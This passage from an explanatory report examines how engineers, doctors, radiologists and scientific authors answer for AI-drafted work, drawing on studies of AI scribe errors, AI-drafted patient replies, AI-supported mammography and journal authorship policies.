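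The NSPE Board was more lenient with earlier design software. In Case 90-6, on computer-aided drafting and design, the Board already worried that engineers would adopt a solution they did not fully understand because the system had served them well before. It still allowed them to seal the drawings if they were competent, reviewed the work in some detail and took full responsibility, and it did not require them to be able to reproduce the output. In Case 98-3, it objected to an engineer with no experience in highway design offering design services after buying a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking.

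There is good reason to be stricter with AI than with conventional analysis programs. A conventional program applies published equations, so an engineer who tests it on a beam with a known answer learns something about how it will handle the next beam. The same test is much weaker evidence of how a language model will handle the next beam.

The test also depends on engineers keeping a skill they may rarely use. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), an industry study based on 21 interviews, says that AI is changing how engineers develop professional judgment and that firms need to rethink training. An engineer who learned the job by checking AI drafts could be licensed and conscientious yet unable to produce the design without the tool.

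### Discipline, borrowed seals and forged ones

No engineering board appears to have published a decision disciplining an engineer over AI-produced work. This is weak evidence of how often engineers seal such work carelessly, because a board can punish a bad design as negligence without knowing whether AI drafted it. Insurers are already asking design firms how they check machine-assisted work, according to Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026).

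Boards report a rise in forged seals. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* describes complaints about design services bought through the freelance websites Fiverr and Upwork. In one case, someone traced to Bangladesh had misused the seals of three engineers. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *Individual License Numbers Removed from Licensee Lookup* explains that the board took individual licence numbers off its website because forgers were using them to make seals.

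Penalties for forging an engineer's seal can be small. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order James E. Taylor* (2026) records a $5,000 fine for forging an engineer's signature and seal on plans for a building alteration. Professional Engineers Ontario's *Toronto firm fined $5,000 for unauthorized use of professional engineer's seal* (2026) reports a C$5,000 fine for a copied seal on an engineering report. None of these accounts mentions AI. The engineers whose seals were forged had not agreed to vouch for the work, so the question of whether they reviewed it properly does not arise.

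An engineer who carelessly seals AI output would be more like those who have let their seals go onto work they did not control. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* describes an engineer in the Virgin Islands who allowed his seal to appear on land surveys, although he had no surveyor's licence and had never visited the properties. In an Oklahoma case summarised in the Nevada Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *The Nevada Connection* (2019), an engineer admitted that on five projects, including a timber structure for the Oklahoma City Zoo, he had sealed documents that were not prepared under his control.

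Maryland's board recommends digital signatures and a protocol for contacting engineers to confirm that they worked on a project. These measures should catch many forgers, but they would not have stopped the engineer in the zoo case. He digitally signed the cover sheet of the calculations himself, on the same day he was first asked for his stamp.

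## Signing AI-drafted clinical notes and patient messages

Many doctors now let software write the first draft of the clinical notes they sign. The note is the main lasting record of what the patient said and what the doctor found. An engineer can redo a calculation months after sealing a drawing, but a doctor can't repeat the consultation to check the note.

### From a recorded visit to a signed note

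An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe the one built into Epic, the records system at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital. The cardiologist asks for the patient's consent and taps a phone, which serves as the microphone. After the visit, the phone uploads the recording, speech recognition turns it into text, and a language model picks out what seems clinically relevant and arranges it as a structured note. The draft appears in the patient's record 15 to 60 seconds later, for the cardiologist to edit and sign.

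The model can also use the patient's existing record. If the cardiologist mentions only a "diuretic", the model can find that the patient takes 20 mg of furosemide a day, which a scribe working from the recording alone could not do. The system deletes the recording after a week, so nobody can then replay the visit to check what someone said.

The next doctor to treat the patient will take the signature to mean that someone who was in the room vouches for the note. Insurers also want the signature before they pay, and Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, may refuse to pay if it is missing. *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, defines a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". When a scribe makes an entry for a doctor, the doctor must sign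 to authenticate the entry and the care, but the scribe need not sign. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that a July 2025 revision explicitly applied the signature requirement to records transcribed by AI or dictation software.

The fact sheet requires a doctor who relies on a medical student's entry to "review and verify" it, but for a scribe's entry it mentions only signing. That made sense for human scribes, whom CGS Medicare (2012), a contractor that handles Medicare claims, described as writing down what the physician dictates and does, without acting independently. An ambient AI scribe determines what to leave out and how to word the diagnosis, so its role is closer to the student's, and a doctor would be wise to review and verify its drafts too.

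A doctor who forgot to sign can send Medicare a separate statement. In sample wording from CGS Medicare, the doctor attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete" to the best of their knowledge, and accepts that falsifying or omitting a material fact could bring civil or criminal liability. It is hard to vouch that a note is complete when an AI selected what went into it.

If the patient later sues, the note becomes evidence. Unutzer, in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, explains that American courts already hold doctors to a duty to prepare competent records, and that using an AI scribe doesn't transfer this duty. A claim over a scribe's error can succeed only if the doctor missed the error, the resulting note fell below the standard of care, and the patient was harmed as a result. That is unlikely for any one visit, but the risk adds up because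 a busy doctor signs thousands of notes a year.

### How drafts go wrong

Some errors come from mishearing, especially of drug names. At OLVG the scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Errors this absurd do little harm, but plausible ones are worse. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a California pilot in which one draft wrongly stated that a patient was on methadone and another confused a medication stopped years ago with one stopped the day before.

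The scribe may also record the words correctly but attribute them to the wrong person. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, in January and February 2026 about Abridge, a commercial scribe. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss chemotherapy orders for someone else, and the scribe put the conversation in the note of the patient in the room.

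Examination findings are a particular problem because a scribe that only listens can't see a rash or feel a lump. The Irvine clinicians therefore narrate their exams, for example by saying "regular rhythm" aloud or naming the arm the patient points to. If a doctor listens to a patient's chest in silence and the draft describes the lungs as clear, that finding is a guess. It may well be right, since most lungs are clear, so it is easy to sign. Drafts can invent other things too. In the California pilot, one included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan.

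Unlike these errors, an omission leaves nothing on the screen for a reader to doubt, and a note with a symptom missing can read as smoothly as a complete one. A radiologist who doubts a drafted report can look at the scan again. But when one California draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, the doctor could notice only by remembering the conversation while reading a fluent account that lacked those facts.

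Missing negatives, the symptoms a patient reports not having, are even harder to catch. Suppose a doctor asks about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the patient says they've had none. If the draft leaves this out, the next doctor can't tell whether the patient didn't have the symptom or nobody asked. Several of the Irvine clinicians said they regularly added such negatives back.

### How often drafts go wrong

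In the California pilot, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might do if nobody corrected it.

| Error | Drafts affected, out of 356 | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
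| Real information included or attributed wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The physicians noticed no errors in about two-thirds of the drafts, but 19 drafts, or 5.3%, had at least one error that scored 4 or 5. If that rate held for all 7,545 drafts, some 400 contained a potentially serious error before editing. It may not have held, because the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the organisers asked for.

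Going by the table, an invention was about twice as likely as an omission to be serious. But the raters were the doctors who had conducted the visits. They typically judged the draft about four hours later, so the study could count an omission only if the doctor remembered the missing detail. The true rate is probably above 18%.

The harm scores are also a poor guide to billing problems. One draft included advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave, and this error scored 0. The Irvine clinicians explained that counselling can justify a higher charge, so an invented sentence about it could support a bill for work that nobody did.

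In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Many drafts had no apparent errors, so light editing alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Editing varied widely between physicians, whose individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. The physician with the lowest average may have had easy visits or may have signed notes without reading them closely, and the percentage doesn't show which.

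A high percentage doesn't prove that clinicians checked the drafts either. According to Guo and colleagues, clinicians edit for many reasons besides accuracy. They shorten long paragraphs and add details that insurers require, such as how many weeks of physical therapy a patient tried before spinal surgery. They also soften diagnoses. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, as legal protection. Softening a diagnosis can also be good medicine, because drafts often presented a diagnosis as settled when the doctor had called it only possible.

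British family doctors also find errors regularly. In August 2025, Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed general practitioners for *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026). The survey included 141 who used a scribe, and 86% of these used Heidi Health. Of the 141, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. At that rate, a doctor who used the scribe for 25 patients a day would have roughly three to seven faulty notes to find. About half of all 141 considered the errors minor or insignificant, but 14% rated them significant to critical. These are the doctors' own estimates, so they can't include errors the doctors missed. Despite the errors they found, 80% said the scribe reduced their documentation time, and 55% thought its notes were better than standard ones.

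### Drafted replies to patients

Patients also write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals use language models to draft the replies. Reviewing a reply should be easier than reviewing a visit note, because the clinician has the patient's message in writing. The clinician sends the reply instead of signing it, but the patient will reasonably take it as the clinician's own advice.

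*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024, when most hospitals trying AI-drafted replies to patients used GPT-4. The professionals used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. Their median response time was 331 seconds when they used a draft and 355 seconds when they didn't, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

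Clinicians rejected about four drafts for every one they used, so spending six seconds reading each rejected draft would cancel the 24 seconds saved by using one. The tool also drafted replies to messages that needed none, since 80% of all messages received no response. The saving may not be due to the drafts at all, because clinicians could have used them mainly for easy questions.

In a less encouraging comparison of 122 physicians at UC San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) found that those with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading messages, saved no time replying, and sent longer replies. Drafts may have other benefits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians saved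 no time but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. It also describes a test in which doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's unedited drafts replying to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients risked severe harm or death.

Models have since improved, and *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) tested some from 2025. The Dartmouth team used nearly all of its 146,000 past exchanges between patients and clinicians to train small models. The tests involved 700 messages, and the commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS) answered only 100 partly synthetic ones. No patient received any of the drafts. Software compared each draft with a clinician's own reply to estimate how much the clinician would have to delete and add. With the best prompt, only about 20% of a Gemini draft matched the clinician's reply, and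 the draft covered about 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. Combining the two measures, the researchers estimated that the best models would reduce editing by about a quarter.

For comparison, one clinician's reply, treated as a draft for another, reduced the estimated editing by only 24%. Competent clinicians answer the same message differently, so a better model could still score badly against any one of them.

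However, some of the differences were more than matters of taste. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but the small models did so in only 2% of theirs before the researchers gave them special training. The untrained models also offered a treatment plan in 82% of drafts, against 19% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might call for a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The training raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%, so this weakness is at least partly fixable.

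Dartmouth's article also warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how long either takes. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that clinicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help much.

The estimated 26% reduction assumes that clinicians edit each message until it is what they would have written. In practice they can save much more time by accepting a different message that seems good enough, and often it will be. But the easiest drafts to accept include those that answer the obvious question and leave out the question about pregnancy. In a 2025 simulation described by Epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits.

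Scribes are more likely to save time overall, because a visit note takes longer to write than most messages. OLVG's cardiologists spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit in a first evaluation. They also had to wait for each draft and check it between patients, and Meijer and de Jong insist on reading every line. They were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found this unsafe with AI drafts. One draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only described earlier cancer treatment.

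### Reviewing one note

Guo and colleagues want hospitals to give clinicians a standard checklist for reviewing drafts. The review order below is based on the errors described above, though nobody seems to have tested it against other orders.

Before opening the draft, the clinician should recall and briefly write down what is probably wrong with the patient, how certain that is, and which facts pointed to it or away from it. The clinician then looks for each point in the draft. Recall has to come first because reading the draft makes it difficult to separate what one remembers from what one has just read. It also works best straight after the visit. By the evening, a doctor who has seen 25 patients may remember little that the drafts don't supply.

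Next, the clinician should compare every drug name and dose with the prescription list rather than rely on memory, and check which drugs the patient has stopped. Conditions attached to a dose need particular care. One of the UC Davis drafts added an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, contrary to the treatment plan.

In the examination findings, the clinician deletes anything they did not personally observe, even if it is probably true, and confirms that left and right are correct. If a relative, interpreter or nurse was present, this is also a good time to check whose symptoms and history the note describes.

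The plan should match the orders and referrals the clinician has made. Timing is easy to get wrong. A UC Davis draft told a patient to have blood drawn in one week, when the doctor had meant one week before the follow-up appointment. The clinician then reads the whole note once from the top, because an error such as a stray line about chemotherapy may not fit any of these categories.

### Who is responsible for the error rate?

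Meijer and de Jong write that clinicians remain fully responsible for what they sign. A good argument for this is that the clinician was in the room, and nobody else in the hospital can supply a symptom that the draft left out. Clinicians would also have less reason to read the drafts if they could blame the software.

The opposing argument is that hospitals and vendors determine how many errors there are to catch. A doctor can't improve the speech recognition or change how confidently the model words a diagnosis, and often doesn't set the length of appointments. The British doctors reported more errors when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complicated history, and when the patient's first language wasn't English. A hospital could find this pattern by comparing thousands of notes, but one doctor would struggle to tell it from chance.

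The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies, have issued guidance that gives hospitals part of the work. According to Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen's summary in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), it recommends that hospitals set up multidisciplinary AI governance committees, test models on their own patients' data and in their own workflows before deployment, and then monitor them for bias and declining performance. They add that it remains unclear in the United States who must validate the models and who is legally liable when something goes wrong. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, also separates the duties of organisations from those of practitioners in its *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* (2026).

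The UC Davis pilot predates the guidance but resembles the local testing it recommends. It also shows why monitoring is hard to sustain. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, yet most physicians did not complete the 20 ratings they were asked for. The hospital would like to rely partly on automatic editing figures in future, but the pilot's figures came from the vendor, and technical problems limited them to 960 of the 7,545 notes.

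The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The clinician is best placed to catch an error in a particular note, while the hospital and vendor are best placed to make errors rarer. It seems fair to hold a doctor responsible for a wrong drug name that a thirty-second check of the prescription list would have caught. It is less fair if the hospital has filled the time saved by the scribe with more patients, leaving the doctor none to review the note. A hospital could also tell its clinicians which kinds of visit produce the most errors, so they could check those notes more carefully or, as Blease and colleagues suggest for some consultations, leave the scribe off.

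## Signing a radiology report after an AI read

AI software can mark a suspicious spot on a scan, score the risk of cancer or draft the whole report. A radiologist who has seen its result can always go back to the scan, but can no longer form an opinion uninfluenced by it. The signature on the report doesn't show whether the radiologist formed an opinion before or after seeing the AI result.

### Who looks first

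Hospitals can combine radiologists and AI in several orders, and the signature adds something different in each.

| Order of work | What the radiologist's signature adds | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist first, then AI | An opinion formed without the AI, and a decision about any disagreement | Whether the radiologist took the disagreement seriously |
| AI first, then radiologist | A decision to accept or overrule the AI | Whether the radiologist would have seen the same thing unprompted |
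| AI as one of two readers | One human opinion where there used to be two | Whether that opinion was independent of the AI |
| AI clears normal scans alone | Nothing about the scans that the AI clears | Whether the AI missed something on one of them |

vRad, an American company whose radiologists read scans remotely, has the radiologist go first. According to Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the company runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the two disagree, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back, but the first radiologist decides whether to amend the report.

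When AI clears scans alone, someone has to vouch for the threshold, the score below which no radiologist reads the scan. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, explains in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that with a cautious threshold, fewer diseased scans go unread but radiologists have more to read. Outside radiology, an AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease met its regulator's targets in a trial without a specialist checking each result.

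### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that fewer human readings can preserve quality comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial assigned half of the women to this double reading and half to reading with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

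Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. They also did 44% fewer readings, roughly 1.1 per woman instead of two.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't show whether the single reader missed more than two readers would have. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is an 18% increase, so the method passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces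 interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the raw count, 82 against 93, but chance could explain the difference.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

The extra detections are harder to interpret. AI support led to about 74 more cancers being found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would presumably have found many of the others, and some might never have harmed anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer,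 as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

MASAI supports replacing two signatures with one on most mammograms, but not removing the last one, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which used Norwegian screening data, suggests what the last reader contributes. The software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would have read each of the other 12.9%, and nobody would have read them if the AI had cleared every mammogram below the top score by itself. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, and a screening programme would probably choose a lower threshold for letting the AI clear scans alone.

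Good results in one country may not carry over to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past British mammograms. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new mammograms differed from the old ones. A radiologist who relies on the AI as a second reader can't detect such a shift from one patient's mammogram.

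Hospitals can also keep both human readers and add the AI as a third. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. A high AI score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This improved on conventional reading and kept both human opinions independent, but the radiologists still did all the reading.

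### When the AI is wrong

MASAI compared two whole methods of screening, so it doesn't show how often a wrong AI result misled a radiologist. Experiments that plant wrong results test this more directly. In the best-known one, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, those rates were 80% and 20%.

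Newer studies also find that wrong AI results mislead readers, though less uniformly than in that experiment. The 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that experience protects radiologists from false alarms, and the 2023 result suggests that it doesn't protect them fully.

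*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also from 2025, shows that AI can mislead people and still help on average. Participants' accuracy reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. Based on the overall figures, even an AI that was right only half the time would have raised average accuracy. But patients most need the signatory to have looked independently when the AI is wrong.

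### Drafted reports

Radiologists can also start from a report that the AI has written. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) tested this in live care at a Chicago hospital system. Across 11,980 X-ray readings with AI drafts, documentation became 15.5% more efficient, and radiologists who rated the reports found no change in clinical accuracy. The result is encouraging, but the study was not a randomised trial, and average accuracy could stay the same if the drafts introduced some errors and helped radiologists catch others. An earlier pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), planted errors in some simulated drafts and found that accuracy did not fall, but it compared just 30 reports written from drafts with 29 written from a normal template.

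A bad AI draft will not necessarily look bad to the radiologist. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports had missed something. Because these rates are so similar, a radiologist who discards the draft and starts again will not necessarily produce a better report.

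A mistake in a radiology report can be a single word. According to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a fluent report that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side could lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the chest. Another language model cannot be relied on to catch errors in the draft. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested two models on radiology reports and found, as their title states, that *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, though both models are now old.

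### What mock jurors decided

American radiologists also have to consider how a missed finding would look to a jury. vRad's chief medical officer told Carey that the average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 scans, or about one every seven years.

In an experiment published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people whether a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer had met the duty of care. Each participant read one version of the story. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

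| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the abnormality, and less when they also learned its error rate, though this second effect was weaker in the cancer case. In *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is magic until someone tells them how often it errs. The leniency isn't entirely logical, because if half of the AI's alerts are false, an alert still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again.

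The second experiment, published in March 2026, varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with symptoms of a possible stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, 74.7% of participants found a breach of duty. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did.

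Carey says the jurors penalised radiologists who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but the radiologist overruled it in both versions. Perhaps the jurors saw the unaided reading as a sign of real effort. That reading didn't help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed then and again after the AI's warning.

These stories, or vignettes, are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size in court. Because participants were randomly assigned, the change in wording probably caused the change in blame. But they answered an online questionnaire, without hearing opposing experts or arguing with other jurors, and most real claims settle before trial. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. Vignettes also begin after the harm, so they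 can't show which order of work would harm fewer patients.

People other than jurors may also penalize doctors for overruling AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave a story about a chemotherapy dose to the American and German public and to German doctors. The doctors stood in for the medical experts that German courts appoint. When the AI's advice matched standard care, all three groups considered accepting it more reasonable than rejecting it. The German doctors rated acceptance 6.03 out of 7 and rejection 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it received about the same ratings.

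### The cost of disagreeing

Reading every scan twice could use up the time that AI saves. MASAI cut the work to about 1.1 readings per woman. If each radiologist had to read every mammogram without the AI and then again with it, and the second reading took half as long as the first, the 44% saving would shrink to about 16%. If the second reading took just as long, the new method would take more time than having two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Bernstein leaves it to each practice to weigh reading time against liability, but a practice under pressure to read more scans has an obvious reason to choose the single reading.

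Fear of overruling the AI can then make that single reading less independent. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software that looks for brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, yet 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. One wrote that the software could "frame" them. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could find the ignored warning years later.

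A radiologist who overrules a correct alert may be sued, while one who goes along with a false alert usually causes an unnecessary scan. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the jury experiments, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with the AI, while patients bear the anxiety and everyone shares the expense. Some deference is sensible, since catching a bleed is worth an extra scan. But if the radiologist signs the report out of fear, the doctor who ordered the scan will wrongly think the radiologist reached the same conclusion as the AI.

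The survey recorded radiologists' feelings rather than their actions, so it can't show how often this happens. A hospital could find out by having radiologists save a brief opinion before the AI result appears, at least on a random sample of scans, and tracking how often they change it and whether the change was right. That would take less time than reading every scan twice in full. It would also give the hospital local error rates to show a jury, which the first experiment suggests would help a radiologist who had reasonably disagreed with the AI.

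### What professional bodies advise

European guidelines recommend that two readers examine each screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists. The programme would have to change that rule to adopt MASAI's single reading. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel is more favourable to the change, and says the MASAI results confirm a role for AI-supported reading in future breast screening.

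Advice about the number of readers doesn't settle whether they should look at the images before seeing the AI result. Radiologists also disagree about who should be responsible for an AI error. In a European Society of Radiology survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

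## Answering for a scientific paper

Radiologists disagree about who should answer for an AI error, but scientific journals agree that the people named as authors answer for everything in a paper, including the parts that software wrote. People named as authors also claim to have helped produce the work. When an AI system produces most of a paper, it becomes hard to find anyone who can answer for all of it and who also helped produce it.

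### What an author agrees to

Thousands of journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria that every named author must meet. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data or analysis, have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, have approved the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Raising the money or editing the language isn't enough by itself.

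Under the last criterion, the author promises to ensure that questions about any part of the paper are "appropriately investigated and resolved". This is narrower than promising that the whole paper is right, so a statistician who can't read a biopsy slide can honestly agree to it. She needs to know which co-author read the slides and have confidence in that person's integrity, and ICMJE asks for both.

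The first criterion is harder to apply. Suppose an AI system chooses the question, runs the analysis and writes the draft, and a researcher reads it critically and approves it. The researcher meets the last three criteria but perhaps not the first, while the AI system fails the last. Under a literal reading of the rules, the paper has no author. A researcher who reviews the analysis and works out what it means has probably done enough interpretation to qualify, so the rules at least give researchers a reason to do that work.

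### Why an AI system cannot be an author

By January 2023 a handful of papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, and journals reacted within weeks. In February the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors and publishers, issued a statement that is still the current version on its website (COPE, 2023). ICMJE added its own rule in May, and its latest revision, announced in ICMJE (2026), added a further section on AI. The *Science* journals at first banned AI-written text, but in November 2023 they lifted the ban and required authors to acknowledge AI use (Times Higher Education, *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, 2023).

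| Policy | Date | Why an AI system cannot be an author | Where authors disclose AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | May 2023, expanded January 2026 | Chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work" | Cover letter and paper |
| COPE | February 2023 | AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" | Methods or a similar section |
| *Science* | January 2023, revised November 2023 | AI tools "do not meet the *Science* journals' criteria for authorship" | Cover letter and acknowledgements |
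| *Nature* | January 2023 | Authorship carries accountability, "which cannot be effectively applied to LLMs" | Methods, except for copy-editing |

Almost all other journals agree that an AI can't be an author. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 97 of 100 journals barred AI authors and the other three didn't state a position. Journals agree much less about whether to allow AI-generated content. In that survey 77 journals allowed it and 16 prohibited it, but *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found that, of 84 journals with AI rules, 22 allowed it and 38 prohibited it.

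The policies briefly make the same argument. An author must be answerable for the work, which means being able to respond to questions about it, correct it, and face a penalty for carelessness. An AI system cannot do this, so it cannot be an author.

AI systems can do part of what answering for a paper requires. A model can respond to questions about the paper, and with a complete log of the work it might answer better than a professor who has forgotten the details. Without the log, it has to guess from the published text like any other reader. Its developer may also have withdrawn it by the time someone asks. A model can draft a correction too, but somebody has to keep it running and authorize it to ask the journal to publish the correction.

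The premise is much stronger for penalties. A journal that banned a model would not deprive it of anything it is known to care about. COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. A company can do both, and audit firms sign opinions in their own names, so a developer could in principle agree to answer for its model's papers. The developer would then be the accountable party, but ICMJE would still want individual people to take responsibility, because it allows a group's name on a paper only if the paper identifies the members who do so.

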